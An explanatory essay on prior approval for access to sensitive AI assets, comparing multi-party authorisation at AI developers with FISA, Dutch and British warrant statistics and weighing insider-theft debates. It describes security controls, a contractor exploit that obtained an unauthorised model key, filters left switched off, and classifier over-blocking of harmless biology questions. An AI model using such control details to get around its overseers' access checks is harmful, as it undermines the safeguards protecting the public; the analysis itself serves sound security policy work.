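# Prior approval for access to sensitive AI: what makes the review meaningful

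## What is being approved, by whom, and why before access

In a pre-authorisation review, someone other than the applicant decides, before access begins, whether to allow it and on what conditions. Judges do this when police ask for a search warrant. AI developers now do it for their most dangerous systems, and in 2026 the US government began subjecting the developers to such reviews. These reviewers usually approve requests. People disagree about whether a review that nearly always ends in approval restrains anyone. The answer depends on practical details, such as what the reviewer sees, who pays the reviewer and what happens once access has begun.

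### The assets

A sensitive AI asset is something whose misuse or theft could do serious harm. The main ones are model weights, unrestricted models and restricted frontier models.

Model weights are the numbers that a model learns in training. *Securing AI Model Weights*, from the research organisation RAND, describes them as the parameters that "encode the core intelligence of an AI". Whoever copies them can run the model on other hardware, without the developer's filters or logs, and can train it further, for example to stop refusing requests. Weights are files, so a developer has something definite to lock up. RAND's *Securing AI Algorithmic Insights* (2026) contrasts them with the know-how behind a model, which is held in code, documents and people's heads. An employee can pass some of that know-how on in a brief conversation, and an approval procedure can do much less to prevent this.

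An unrestricted model is a version that does not refuse harmful requests, or that runs without the usual filters. Training teaches a model to decline such requests, and separate classifiers (programs that read what goes in and comes out) block much of what gets past that training. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5.1 and Claude Mythos 5.1 uses the common name "helpful-only" for a version without any safeguards. Someone with access to such a model gets its answers but not its weights, and there is some evidence of how much those answers help a person planning harm. Anthropic's risk report of February 2026 described a trial in which participants had two days to plan how to acquire a biological weapon. People with only the internet scored 25% on the graders' rubric. People with Claude Opus 4, its safeguards removed, scored 63%, plus or minus 13 points, though every one of them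 still made critical errors. Opus 4 is now an old model, and by June 2026 Anthropic thought that Mythos 5 without safeguards could give significant help even to well-resourced attackers.

A restricted frontier model is one of the most capable AI models, and its developer offers it only to people it has vetted. Anthropic's Mythos 5.1, for example, has the same weights as the public model, Fable 5.1. Fable blocks risky work in biology and cybersecurity, and Mythos blocks less of it. The name "Mythos" doesn't show how much less, and Anthropic describes the model in one part of the system card as relaxing certain safeguards and in another as having none. A reviewer should find out which description is correct before approving "Mythos access."

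An access request needs to specify more than the asset. Kembery, Bucknall and Simpson (2024), in *Position Paper*, split an access decision into the group that gets access, the aspect of the model it can access, and the style of access, such as sampling outputs, inspecting the model or fine-tuning it. A usable application specifies all three, plus an end date.

### Who asks whom

Sometimes the applicant is an employee and the reviewer is a colleague. Anthropic's *Frontier Model Security* (2023) describes an arrangement in which nobody has standing access to critical systems, and anyone who needs access asks a coworker for a limited period and gives a business reason. This is multi-party authorisation, a rule that no one can obtain access without the approval of at least one other person. By May 2025 Anthropic listed a two-party version among its protections for model weights. The rule guards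 against dishonest insiders, who may include the reviewer's boss. The research organisation Forethought argues in *AI-Enabled Coups* (2025) that controls on models without guardrails should hold against senior executives too, though this puts a reviewer who reports to one in an awkward position.

Outside organisations also apply to developers for access. In its application form, *Request Trusted Access for Biology Research*, OpenAI asks for a verifiable identity and affiliation and for a research purpose that fits the institution's mission. The reviewer does not know the applicant, cannot see what happens in its offices, and works for the company selling the access. One approval may also cover many people. Anthropic reported in February 2026 that one life sciences company could use up to 10,000 exemptions from Anthropic's filters. Since November 2025, Anthropic has granted exemptions at large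 organisations person by person, though it still assesses security for the organisation as a whole.

When a government must approve access, the developer becomes the applicant. On 12 June 2026 the US Commerce Secretary directed Anthropic to suspend all foreign nationals' access to Fable 5 and Mythos 5. Anthropic then cut off every customer, according to *Gatekeeping the Frontier*, an analysis by the British defence think tank RUSI. Anthropic later restored Mythos 5 to a set of US organisations after the government approved, according to its *Claude Mythos 5.2*. A developer and a government can also review the same request together, as Anthropic and the US government do for each applicant to the highest tier of Anthropic's *Cyber Verification Program* (2026), which relaxes safeguards for security professionals.

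### One request from start to finish

The same programme shows the stages of a request. For example, a small firm whose clients pay it to break into their systems and report security flaws might request the middle tier, Red Team Access, which covers offensive work such as writing exploits.

An administrator applies once for the whole firm, describes the work and verifies the firm's identity. A firm can submit a recognised credential, such as a testing accreditation, as evidence. A firm without one must show a business registration at least a year old, public information about its services, two testers with certificates in offensive security, and a redacted contract, test report or client reference from the past 12 months. Anthropic prefers evidence that it can check independently, such as an entry in a public registry, and warns that a LinkedIn profile or a screenshot usually isn't enough.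 The firm also attests to its own security measures, such as background checks and controls on staff devices, so this part of the application rests largely on the firm's word.

Anthropic aims to decide within two weeks, but in October 2026 it was taking longer because of high demand. A firm that qualifies for the lower tier gets that access while it waits, and a rejected firm can reapply after seven days, perhaps with better evidence.

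Approval covers up to 75 people, all from the team that the firm named. They may use the access on the firm's own systems and for independent bug hunting, but not for client work, so it is of little use to a firm whose business is testing other people's systems. Client work requires a second approval, under which clients receive finished results but do not get access to the model. Software enforces some of these limits. If a firm using Anthropic's developer console exceeds its number of seats, all its workspaces lose the special access until it is back within the limit.

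During use, Anthropic by default retains data from everyone in the programme to look for misuse, and it may narrow or withdraw access at any time. OpenAI leaves some of the later checking to the customer, who must name a person to oversee access and must report suspected misuse within 24 hours. These later checks matter because the approved group changes. The testing firm can add people from its named team without applying again, so a tester who joins in month four may get access based on the firm's own background check.

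### Why the decision comes first

The argument for requiring approval before access is simplest for model weights. Kembery and colleagues point out that nobody can retract a model once it is public and downloadable, so one bad decision can pose a threat indefinitely. They are writing about deliberate release, but a stolen copy is just as hard to get back. Anthropic considers its security good enough to make theft difficult for most attackers, but excludes sophisticated insiders and state-backed attackers from that claim. An insider with approved access is already past many of the security controls, so the approval is one of the last points at which a colleague can refuse.

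The argument for approval before access is weaker for a model that stays on the developer's servers, since the developer can close the account. Whether monitoring users is enough depends on how quickly misuse does damage. Anthropic expects that a non-expert trying to make a biological weapon would need dozens of answers over weeks or months, which would give a monitor time to notice, but it is not confident of this. Someone might get a detailed plan in a single session and carry it out without further help, in which case closing the account would achieve very little. Software for breaking into a computer likewise keeps working after its author loses access to the model.

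Monitoring can also fail without anyone noticing. *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off* (2026), an article on the technology news site The Next Web, describes an example from Anthropic's August 2026 risk report. For eleven months, an internal setting switched off blocking filters for the traffic of roughly 50,000 contract workers and stopped the system from recording flagged exchanges. Outside vendors had vetted the workers, often with screening too weak to stop even a less skilled attacker. In a separate incident, a few contractors exploited a flaw to obtain a key that for about two weeks gave access to Mythos Preview, one of Anthropic's most capable models at the time. Anthropic contained the problem within 90 minutes of learning about it, but it learned from an outside tip, after the route had been open for several weeks.

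Anthropic later searched the contractors' transcripts and found no clearly concerning misuse. The case supports prior approval only up to a point, because a review covers only the access that someone thinks to submit, and Anthropic's February report had not counted these platforms as a source of risk.

### What it costs

A reviewer can make a wrong approval, granting a request that fails the standard, or a wrong refusal, turning down one that meets it. Anthropic lists wrong approval among the ways an attacker might get help from its models. The attacker might become a trusted customer or steal a trusted customer's key, which Anthropic calls unlikely, "though not implausible".

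Wrong refusals are harder to see because they usually mean that some work never happens. Kembery and colleagues list the losses as including useful applications that nobody builds and safety research that comes too late. If today's models are fairly harmless and later ones are not, now is the time to study them, and researchers whom developers keep out cannot make up the lost time later. Applicants also lose time waiting for a decision, even when they are rightly approved.

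Review also gives power to whoever runs it. RUSI asks who sets the tiers of access, on what published criteria, and what recourse people have if they are denied access. A firm that Anthropic turns down can apply again, but Anthropic also decides the new application. Forethought warns that a few executives or officials with exclusive access to AI far more capable than today's could use it to seize power, and argues that developers should therefore share capabilities with several independent parties. Even someone who doubts the risk of a coup can accept part of this argument, because refusing every outsider leaves the AI with the people who control access, which is safe only if they can be trusted.

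### What courts can and cannot show

Prior approval of AI access is only a few years old, so much of the evidence on how reviewers behave has to come from elsewhere. Courts have the longest records. To get an ordinary search warrant, a police officer swears to certain facts, and a judge or magistrate decides whether they give good enough reason to expect evidence of a crime in the place to be searched. The US Foreign Intelligence Surveillance Court, or FISA court, which Congress created in 1978, does something similar for national-security surveillance. Its judges work in secret and usually *ex parte*, hearing only the applicant. An AI developer's reviewer is in much the same position, because they hear one side's account and must decide before anything has happened.

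The comparison is weak in other respects. A judge does not work for the police, but an AI reviewer often works for the company that employs the applicant or wants the applicant's business. Warrant applicants are officials who will return with more requests and face penalties for lying under oath, while an applicant to an AI company may be a stranger using a false name. A warrant intrudes on a particular person, who can often challenge an ordinary search later if it leads to a prosecution, whereas the victims of a misused model are unknown in advance and could be very numerous. Court records are therefore better evidence of how reviewers behave than of how many AI requests should be refused.

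### A thousand requests

A hypothetical developer receives 1,000 requests a year for access to an unrestricted model. A reviewer who knew all the facts would refuse ten and grant the other 990, but the real reviewer does not know which ten to refuse. Some of the ten may come from applicants who are not criminals but ask for far more access than their work requires.

A reviewer could approve or refuse every application without reading any of them. Approving them all produces ten wrong approvals and no wrong refusals, so the catch rate (the share of those ten applications that the reviewer refuses or corrects) is zero. Refusing them all raises the catch rate to 100% but produces 990 wrong refusals.

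Reading a request file helps because it changes the reviewer's estimate of how likely the request is to be bad. Let *A* be the harm from an average wrong approval and *R* the harm from an average wrong refusal. Before reading, the reviewer knows only that one request in 100 is bad. The expected harm is 0.01 × *A* from approving and 0.99 × *R* from refusing, so refusal is better only if *A* is more than 99 times *R*. Now suppose the reviewer finds something odd in the file that raises the chance of a bad request to one in five. Refusal is then better if *A* is more than four times *R*. Conditions on access, such as a shorter period or closer logging, can reduce *A* and so weaken the case for refusing.

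In a typical request, an engineer at the company wants two weeks' access to build a misuse test, a set of tasks that measures how much the model could help someone do harm. The ordinary version is no use for this because it would mostly refuse. The request is very probably one of the 990, but the reviewer still has to ask whether an older unrestricted model would do, whether access ends automatically on day 14, and who else will be able to read the answers, since a test that covers weapons may produce real help with them. If the reviewer wrongly refuses the request, the company may release the model without finding out what it can do for an attacker.

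## What a high approval rate shows

The reviewer at the hypothetical developer should approve 990 of the 1,000 requests, so a 99% approval rate would be no cause for alarm. But a reviewer who barely reads the files could reach the same rate, so it wouldn't show that the review was careful. Critics and defenders of the FISA court have argued over this problem for years. The court's record is a good place to start because two official bodies count its decisions and get very different results.

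### The rubber-stamp charge

Between 1979 and 2012, US agencies submitted 33,900 requests to the FISA court, and the judges denied eleven. Conor Clarke's *Is the Foreign Intelligence Surveillance Court Really a Rubber Stamp?* (2014) puts the approval rate at 99.97% and collects critics' responses to it. The law professor Laura Donohue, for example, told the Senate that the rate raised a serious question about whether the court was doing its job.

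Eleven denials in 33,900 requests is about one in 3,000. If the judges denied every request that deserved it, government officials, writing in secret with no opponent to check their facts, overreached or got something important wrong only once in about 3,000 requests. That would be a remarkably low rate of failure for any large organisation, so it is more likely that the judges missed some requests they should have denied.

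The judges reply that the figure leaves out most of what they do. Reggie Walton (2013), then the court's presiding judge, described the procedure in letters to Congress. The government normally submits a proposed application at least seven days before it wants a ruling. A lawyer on the court's staff reads it, often calls the government with questions, and writes an analysis for the judge that points out any weaknesses. The judge forms a preliminary view, which the staff lawyer passes on to the government. The government can then add information, narrow the request, ask for a hearing, file the application unchanged or drop it. The approval rate covers only the applications that the government went on to file.

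From July to September 2013, the court kept a tally and found that its questions or actions had led to substantive changes in 24.4% of matters. James Boasberg, who sat on the court from 2014 to 2021, put the figure at about 20% at a conference in March 2026, according to the legal news service MLex (2026). He said judges ask, for example, how the government knows that the target will be using a computer, "as opposed to his wife".

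These percentages are a partial answer. Walton's figure includes changes to the information in the application as well as changes to the surveillance. If a judge asks for another paragraph of evidence and then approves exactly what the government first proposed, the application has more support but the surveillance is no narrower. The request still tests the application to some extent, because the government can't supply evidence that doesn't exist. Walton warned that most of these exchanges were informal, so it could be "a judgment call" whether a change was substantial and whether the court alone had caused it.

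Some people drew the opposite lesson from the same letters. In *FISA Court* (2013), a report for the US broadcaster NPR, Larry Abramson noted that the court's staff sometimes met government lawyers two or three times a week, and asked whether this was rigorous oversight or made approval more likely. In *On the FISA Court and "Rubber Stamping"* (2015), Herb Lin suspected that officials, like people in most organisations, got feedback on a draft before submitting it. He thought neither the critics nor the defenders were entirely right, and that critics could still object to the 76% of applications that went through unchanged.

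### Two counts of the same year

Under a 2015 law, the courts' administrators publish their own count of what the FISA court does. The U.S. Department of Justice (2026) reported both that count and its own for 2025 in one letter to Congress.

The department counted 254 final applications from the government for electronic surveillance, physical searches or both, of which 250 included electronic surveillance. The court approved all 250 and modified the orders in eight cases. The courts counted 257 proposed applications for the same two powers. The judges granted 157 as proposed, modified 82, denied 15 in part and denied three in full.

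The department's figures put the approval rate for electronic surveillance at 100%. The courts' figures put it at 61% counting only requests granted as proposed, 93% including modified requests, and 99% also including partly denied requests.

The two counts are compatible because the courts' administrators count proposed applications, while the Justice Department counts only final ones. Suppose the government proposes to monitor five phones and the judge sees enough evidence for only four. The staff lawyer tells the government, which files a final application for four phones, and the judge signs it. The department records an approval without modification, while the administrators record a partial denial. If the judge objects to all five phones and the government gives up, the administrators record a denial and the department records nothing, because there is no final application. The courts'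 total is larger by three, probably because it includes the three complete denials.

The Administrative Office of the U.S. Courts, which compiles the courts' count, said in its report for 2024 that it counts an order as modified if, for example, the judge shortened the surveillance, changed the description of a target or added a duty to report back to the court. It does not count cases in which the government only supplied more facts. Its figure is therefore narrower than Walton's and will be harder for critics to dismiss as paperwork. But it still combines changes of very different importance, since halving the surveillance period and requiring one extra report each count as a modification.

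In 2024, the judges decided 307 applications for these powers and granted 228 of them (74%) as proposed. In 2025, they granted 61% as proposed. The totals are consistent with either the judges becoming stricter or the government's drafts becoming worse.

An AI developer has to make the same choice about what to count. Say an engineer asks for 90 days with an unrestricted model, the reviewer replies that two weeks would be enough, and the engineer edits the form. If the software keeps only the final version, the log will show a routine approval. Anyone reading the log will then be unable to tell a reviewer who cuts back a third of requests from one who cuts back none.

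### What the rate can reveal

Even a well-kept log gives an approval rate that mixes several things together. Let *b* be the share of requests that fail the standard, *c* the catch rate and *w* the share of good requests that the reviewer wrongly refuses. If a request counts as approved only when it goes through as submitted, and the reviewer leaves good requests unchanged unless refusing them, then

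approval rate = 1 − [*b* × *c* + (1 − *b*) × *w*]

In the example of 1,000 requests, ten are bad, so *b* is 0.01. A perfect reviewer refuses those ten and approves the other 990. The approval rate is 1 − [0.01 × 1 + 0.99 × 0], or 99%.

Now take a reviewer who ignores the files and refuses 1% of requests at random. Both *c* and *w* are 0.01, so the approval rate is 1 − [0.01 × 0.01 + 0.99 × 0.01], which is again 99%. On average this reviewer refuses 0.1 of the ten bad requests and 9.9 of the good ones. A manager who saw only the approval rates could not tell the two reviewers apart.

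The approval rate does, however, limit the catch rate. Reviewers can't catch more bad requests than they refuse or correct, so the catch rate, *c*, can be no higher than (1 − approval rate) ÷ *b*, where *b* is the share of requests that are bad. If 1% of the 33,900 FISA requests were bad, that makes 339, and by denying eleven requests the reviewers caught at most about 3% of them. If only one request in 3,000 was bad, the same eleven denials could have included nearly all the bad ones.

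People can draw opposite conclusions from the 99.97% approval rate because they disagree about how many bad requests reached the judges in final form. The changes that judges demanded earlier reduced that number, since a bad request corrected at the draft stage was no longer bad when the government filed it.

### Do applicants screen their own requests?

Clarke argues that few bad requests reach the FISA court because the government has little reason to send them. An application takes up lawyers' and intelligence officers' time, and losing is embarrassing for lawyers who will appear before the same judges again. After tens of thousands of requests, the lawyers also have a good idea of what the judges will accept, and in doubtful cases the judge tells them before they file.

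The advance warning is especially important to the argument. Without it, the government might reasonably file requests that each had an 80% chance of success, and would lose one in five of them. The warning lets the lawyers learn how to strengthen a request or that they should drop it. Denials can then almost disappear even though the judges' standards shape what the government asks for.

As evidence, Clarke points to other *ex parte* proceedings. Courts approved 99.93% of 50,419 requests for ordinary criminal wiretaps between 1968 and 2012. In the year to September 2008, they approved 760 of 763 requests for delayed-notice warrants, which let police search a place and tell the owner later. Many judges with varied politics made these decisions, so it is hard to attribute the FISA court's rate to the particular judges who sit on it. James Carr, a former FISA judge, thought the court approved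 so many requests because the legal standard was low. Clarke uses the figures to argue against this, since police must justify more to get a delayed-notice warrant but succeed about as often.

The comparison shows that the FISA court is not unusual, but not that it is careful, because the figures would look the same if judges were rubber-stamping wiretaps too. Clarke accepts that this objection is credible, but replies that it then applies to one-sided hearings in general.

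Political scientists and computer scientists have built formal models of applicants who anticipate the reviewer's decision, and these support part of Clarke's argument. Carpenter and Ting's *Regulatory Errors with Endogenous Agendas* (2007) models a firm that knows more than the regulator about the quality of its product. The firm can pay for public tests, submit the product or abandon it. The regulator, whose standard is higher than the firm's, then approves or rejects any product submitted. The prospect of rejection deters firms from submitting the worst products, but they still submit products just below the standard, which the regulator can rarely distinguish from products that meet it.

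In Carpenter and Ting's model, when submitting costs more, the regulator takes a submission as a better sign of quality and approves more readily, which makes it more likely that a bad product gets through. The reviewer of an AI access request runs a similar risk if they think nobody would fill in such a long form without a good reason. Carpenter and Ting compared their theory with US drug approvals and found support for a different prediction, about how errors vary with firm size. The result about submission costs remains theoretical.

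*Strategic Hypothesis Testing* (Hossain, Chen and Chen, 2025) studies a regulator who announces in advance how strong the statistical evidence for a product must be. A company applies if its chance of passing, multiplied by the revenue from approval, at least covers the cost of the trials. An easier test makes applying worthwhile for companies with weaker products. A harder test deters them, but it may also deter companies with good products that would earn little. The approval rate doesn't reflect that loss because it counts only companies that applied.

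The same reasoning gives a rough condition for self-screening in an access review. Take an applicant who knows that the request is bad. Let *V* be what access is worth to this person, *C* the cost of applying and *L* the loss if the reviewer catches the request, such as a lost job. Applying pays if

(1 − *c*) × *V* − *C* − *c* × *L* > 0

so the applicant stays away only if they expect a catch rate of at least (*V* − *C*) ÷ (*V* + *L*). Suppose access is worth 100, applying costs 1 and being caught costs nothing more. The reviewer would have to catch 99% of bad requests to deter this applicant. If being caught costs another 100, a catch rate of about 50% is enough.

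People are deterred by the catch rate they expect. If applicants believe that the reviewer never refuses or corrects anything, they treat *c* as zero and will apply whenever access is worth more than the trouble of applying. They might still hold back for other reasons, such as professional pride or a strict boss, but the reviewer deserves no credit for that. Anyone who defends a high approval rate by citing self-screening therefore has to explain why applicants expect to be refused.

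A reasonable explanation for the FISA court's high approval rate is that judges signal their objections before the government files. They also sometimes refuse outright. In a January 2025 opinion released by the Office of the Director of National Intelligence (ODNI, 2025), the court rejected the government's proposed use of a surveillance technique because it did not meet legal requirements.

In AI, the explanation holds for a developer's own engineers, who know what their colleagues will accept and could lose their jobs, but not for a stranger using a false name, who loses little if rejected and can soon reapply. With strangers, advance feedback may backfire, because telling applicants what is missing from a file can help an impostor write a better story as well as help an honest firm supply the evidence.

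### The Dutch and British records

Clarke's argument implies that experienced applicants should rarely be refused, and the Netherlands is a good place to test this. The Dutch intelligence services apply to the same committee, the TIB, about 90 times a week, and they may not normally use their most intrusive powers until it has found a minister's approval lawful. The TIB found 2.3% of requests unlawful in 2022, 4.4% in 2023, 3.6% in 2024 (159 of 4,445) and 4.5% in 2025 (206 of 4,615), so the services have not learned to avoid refusals.

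One likely reason is that a Dutch refusal is often not final. In 2025 the services amended and resubmitted nearly 70% of the rejected requests, and the committee then approved them. The services either abandoned the other 60 requests, 1.3% of the total, or resubmitted them without success. A Dutch refusal followed by a successful resubmission looks a lot like what the US courts' administrators call a modification.

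Some of the other refusals came from real disagreement. The services often wanted to use their powers on people who posed no threat themselves but might have information about someone who did. The committee accepts this in some circumstances, but not on the scale the services would like. An applicant may know what the reviewer thinks and still apply, believing that the reviewer is wrong or might give way this time.

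The 2025 report also has some direct evidence on self-screening. The committee considered many of its refusals avoidable, because the services had left out required information or described a surveillance method incompletely. Such errors accounted for over a quarter of the refusals of requests from the general intelligence service, the AIVD, and about 15% of those from its military counterpart. The committee attributed the errors partly to decisions, mainly at the AIVD, to do less internal legal checking. This is the committee's interpretation, and it explains only part of the rise in refusals. Still, it suggests that an approval rate can fall because applicants have become careless, even if the reviewer hasn't changed.

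A refusal can also be a mistake. In 2025 the Dutch defence minister appealed against one of the committee's refusals, and the country's highest administrative court annulled it because the committee had misunderstood how far the minister's permission extended and how the military service would reduce the data it collected. The court told the committee to decide again, but the annual total of 206 refusals still includes the annulled one.

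British refusals are much rarer. A Judicial Commissioner must approve the most intrusive British warrants after a minister or senior officer has agreed to them. IPCO's *Annual Report of the Investigatory Powers Commissioner 2024* (2025), the latest available, lists 13 refusals in 2024. The categories in which the commissioners could refuse add up to roughly 7,200 decisions, so they refused about 0.2%. Eight of the 13 refusals were for warrants to hack into particular devices. Commissioners asked applicants for clarification in another 93 cases, and approved most of these after an explanation or a revision.

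Staff at the same office decide on requests for communications data, which covers who contacted whom, when and where, but not what they said. In 2024 they made 320,539 decisions. They authorised 291,345 requests, returned 29,129 for rework and rejected 65. Their approval rate was 91% if returns count as refusals and 99.98% if returns are left out.

IPCO presents the returns as a sign of how closely its staff look at each application, but the recorded reasons for them give a more mixed picture. Of those reasons, 30% concerned whether the data was necessary and whether the intrusion was proportionate. Another 10% were problems with dates or times, and 10% concerned a box that the applicant had wrongly ticked or left blank. Catching a wrong date is useful because the error could expose the wrong person's data, but it takes less judgement than deciding that the police do not need the data.

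The choice of measure even changes which reviewer looks strictest:

| Reviewer | Approved as first submitted | Refused in the end |
|---|---|---|
| FISA court, 2025 (courts' count) | 61% | 1.2% |
| Dutch TIB, 2025 | 95.5% | 1.3% |
| UK Judicial Commissioners, 2024 | about 99% | 0.2% |
| UK communications data staff, 2024 | 91% | 0.02% |

The FISA court looks far more demanding than the Dutch committee when we compare the share of requests approved as first submitted, but their final refusal rates are almost the same. The categories don't match exactly. The Dutch 95.5% includes requests that the committee approved after asking for more information, and the last British figure leaves out applicants who gave up after their applications were returned. The reviewers also apply different laws to different kinds of request, and a minister has already approved everything that the Dutch committee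 sees. We can't tell which reviewer is best at catching bad requests without knowing how many each receives, and none of them publishes an estimate.

### Better figures to ask for

A person judging an AI access review should first ask for a log of what happened to every request as the applicant originally submitted it. The log should separate refusals, cuts, added conditions and requests that the applicant dropped after a question. It should also record exactly what changed, such as "reduced from 90 days to 14", because "modified" could mean that someone corrected a typing error. Returned requests should be tracked to their final outcome, as the Dutch committee does, to show whether applicants narrowed what they wanted or only improved the wording.

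A claim that applicants screen their own requests needs separate evidence. The developer could count the requests that the applicants' managers or lawyers stopped before they reached the reviewer, and record why. If nobody can produce an example, self-screening is a weak explanation for a high approval rate. It would also help to measure how long reviewers spend on each file, as researchers have done for search warrants in Utah.

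None of this measures the catch rate. Clarke concludes that people should pay more attention to what the court approves than to how often it approves. A developer can do that by having a second reviewer decide a random sample of approved requests again without knowing the first decision. Doing the same with a sample of refusals would give an idea of how many were wrong.

Bad requests are rare, so an audit can miss them. Suppose the careless reviewer in the example has approved 990 requests, ten of them bad. If a second reviewer who never makes mistakes checks 100 of the approvals, there is about a one-in-three chance that the sample contains no bad requests and the careless reviewer passes the audit. Checking 300 cuts that chance to about 3%, but means rereading nearly a third of the year's approvals. Developers can address this by submitting test requests, which are made-up applications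 that the reviewer should refuse, because they then know exactly how many bad requests the reviewer has seen.

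## How AI developers decide which access needs approval

Audits and test requests measure how a reviewer handles requests, but they don't cover access that nobody has to request, such as the access Anthropic's 50,000 contractors have. A developer therefore has to decide which access needs approval, and how soon that approval must be renewed, before writing a standard or choosing a reviewer.

### How long an approval lasts

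An AI developer can give an engineer standing access, which lasts until someone removes it. It can also require the engineer to request access when the need arises, and have that access expire automatically. Or it can require a new approval for every use, such as each time the engineer copies a file.

Suppose 40 engineers each need an unrestricted model for two fortnights a year. Standing access leaves 40 accounts open all year, which gives a thief 14,600 account-days to exploit. Access approved for one fortnight at a time cuts that by 92%, to 1,120, and requires 80 approvals a year. If each engineer opens the model 50 times in a fortnight, approving each use separately would take 4,000 decisions a year, and colleagues who have to make that many will probably stop reading the requests.

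Human approval for each use suits actions that are rare and hard to undo, such as copying weights to a machine outside the secure environment. Software can check far more often, and Anthropic's classifiers in effect approve or block every exchange with its public models. To train them, Anthropic sorted possible uses into prohibited ones, clearly permissible ones, and ambiguous ones that could be legitimate but might also help someone make a weapon.

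Many biologists work in that middle group. Anthropic's *AI Safety Level 3 Deployment Safeguards Report* (2025) describes a test in which retraining a classifier to stop new attacks raised its false-alarm rate on a set of advanced biology questions from 17.9% to 21.5%. A biologist who has about a fifth of their harmless questions blocked has a good reason to ask for an exemption. If Anthropic agrees, it relies on one human decision about the biologist instead of automatically blocking each dangerous exchange, so that decision has to be sound.

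### Multi-party authorisation, step by step

In 2023, Anthropic recommended multi-party authorisation, which it compared to a vault that opens only when two people use two keys. Under this approach, engineers have no lasting access to critical systems. Each time they need temporary access, a coworker must first accept their stated reason.

Because nobody has lasting access, a thief who steals one engineer's password doesn't immediately get access to the weights. The stated reason gives the coworker reviewing the request something to question, and lets an investigator compare it with what the engineer did. Automatic expiry removes access from people who finish a project and forget to give it up.

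By May 2025 Anthropic had automated the procedure for model weights as part of AI Safety Level 3 (ASL-3). It introduced this set of protections with Claude Opus 4 because it could not rule out that the model would significantly help people with basic scientific training to make weapons of mass destruction. According to Anthropic's *Activating AI Safety Level 3 Protections* (2025), an employee who needs the weights must log in with a physical security key, write a justification and get a second person's authorisation at the time of the request, and the permission expires after a limited time. The 2025 report describes this procedure only for weights, whereas the 2023 proposal had covered every system used to develop, train, host or deploy frontier models.

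Another ASL-3 control limits how fast data can leave the systems that hold the weights, which makes expiring permissions more useful. If a model's weights filled two terabytes and the limit were one megabyte per second (both figures are invented), copying the whole model would take about 23 days. Someone with an eight-hour permission could remove less than 2% of it, unless they found a way around the limit. Anthropic called its own limits preliminary in 2025 and expected to tighten them until a thief would struggle to finish copying the weights before someone noticed.

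Developers can also reduce the number of requests. Anthropic's public history of its safety policy (2026) includes a plan from October 2024 to give researchers convenient tools that don't touch the model weights directly. A researcher who can run an experiment with those tools doesn't need to request access to the weights.

OpenAI described a similar system in *Securing Research Infrastructure for Advanced AI* (2024). Anyone who wants access to storage containing model weights needs approval from more than one person, and the permission expires unless renewed. Both companies' rules thus depend heavily on the colleague who reviews the request. Whether that colleague can refuse in practice, especially when an executive asks, is a separate problem.

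AI agents complicate these rules because an employee with access may hand work to an agent that uses that access. Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* reports that in August 2026 the company was building controls to prevent staff from accidentally running agents with weaker safeguards than it intended. An approval should therefore specify whether the applicant's agents may also use the access.

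### RAND's levels and the European code

The 2025 version of Google DeepMind's *Frontier Safety Framework* recommends a level of security for each dangerous capability. It takes the levels from RAND's *Securing AI Model Weights*, which defines them by the attackers they should stop. SL1 should stop amateurs, SL2 professional hackers who look for easy targets, SL3 criminal syndicates and insiders, SL4 most operations by leading state hackers, and SL5 the most capable states, even when they make stealing the weights a top priority.

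DeepMind recommends about SL2 for a model that could significantly help with biological weapons or cyberattacks, SL3 for one that could greatly accelerate AI research, and SL4 for one that could automate it. Its recommendation for the weapons risks is therefore one level below SL3, where RAND expects a developer to withstand insiders. DeepMind may protect its weights better in practice, but the recommendation doesn't show that an employee needs a colleague's approval to access them.

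The European Union's *General-Purpose AI Code of Practice* (2025), a voluntary code that developers can follow to show compliance with the EU's AI Act, is more specific about access. Developers that sign it agree to explicitly authorise the people and software that need access to a model's unreleased weights, enforce this with multi-factor authentication, and audit the access at least every six months. They also agree to run background checks on staff who could access the weights. The code requires less than Anthropic's procedure, because a developer could authorise an engineer once and leave the access open until the next audit. On the figures above, that is much closer to 14,600 account-days than to 1,120.

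In the version of its *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) that took effect in July, Anthropic promises to maintain or improve the ASL-3 protections, though the details may change. It also recommends that the whole industry adopt security roughly in line with SL4 once models can help make novel chemical or biological weapons, but says it can't commit to these recommendations on its own.

The wording of such a threshold affects which models it covers. Anthropic's threshold used to cover models that could "significantly help" a capable team develop such weapons. Since May 2026 it has covered only models that can "functionally substitute" for scarce human experts. The Next Web reported that in August Anthropic thought its models might give significant help but did not meet the new threshold. The new wording may describe the danger better, as Anthropic argues, but it also delays when the stronger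 recommendation applies.

### The dispute over insiders

The two-party rule applies to anyone at Anthropic who asks for weights, but Anthropic did not promise that its security would stop such a person from stealing them. On 14 May 2025, shortly before it introduced ASL-3, the company amended a footnote to its policy to exclude all sophisticated insiders from the standard. The footnote had previously explicitly excluded only "highly sophisticated state-compromised insiders".

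A "sophisticated" insider is anyone who has lasting access to systems that process model weights or can request temporary access to them. A basic insider neither has this access nor can request it. The word "sophisticated" is misleading because the definition doesn't depend on skill. Under ASL-3, Anthropic therefore promised strong protection against basic insiders but not against sophisticated ones, even if they were unskilled. At the time, it said it would keep improving its defences against more sophisticated insiders.

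Oliver Habryka, who runs the online forum LessWrong, argued in November 2025 that Anthropic was probably breaking even this narrower promise. The policy listed corporate espionage teams among the attackers it covered. Anthropic's models run in data centres owned by Amazon, Google and Microsoft, which also compete with it in AI. Habryka reasoned that if a senior executive at one of these firms approved a theft, the firm's espionage team could get physical access to the machines and, if competent, extract the weights.

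Jason Clinton, Anthropic's deputy head of information security, replied that the company applied ASL-3 protections in all its cloud environments and had made no exceptions. His colleague Holden Karnofsky said instead that the attack was outside the policy's scope because the people involved would count as insiders. He took "insider" to mean anyone with authorised access, whoever employs them, and cited a US government definition that he thought supported this reading. He also doubted that the cloud companies' executives would attempt such a theft. At this level of capability, he worried mainly about terrorists acting alone or in small groups.

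Habryka thought almost nobody outside Anthropic would read the word that way. He estimated that Karnofsky's definition covered 2,000 to 3,000 people, while he and others had expected 50 to 100. Karnofsky did not believe that thousands of people at partner companies had authorised access. But the footnote refers to access to *systems that process* weights, a much larger category than authorised access to the weights themselves. Karnofsky conceded that he had meant the smaller group. He had asked around but still did not know why the text used the broader phrase.

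They also disagreed about whether the theft was feasible. One commenter pointed out that Amazon designed its Nitro servers so that no employee, however senior, can read a customer's data, and that the security firm NCC Group had found no gaps in this protection. Habryka replied that attackers with unlimited access to hardware have often defeated such designs, and that Anthropic had published a list of protections that most data centres still lacked. He estimated a chance of about 6% that any of the three companies would think an attempt worthwhile within a year.

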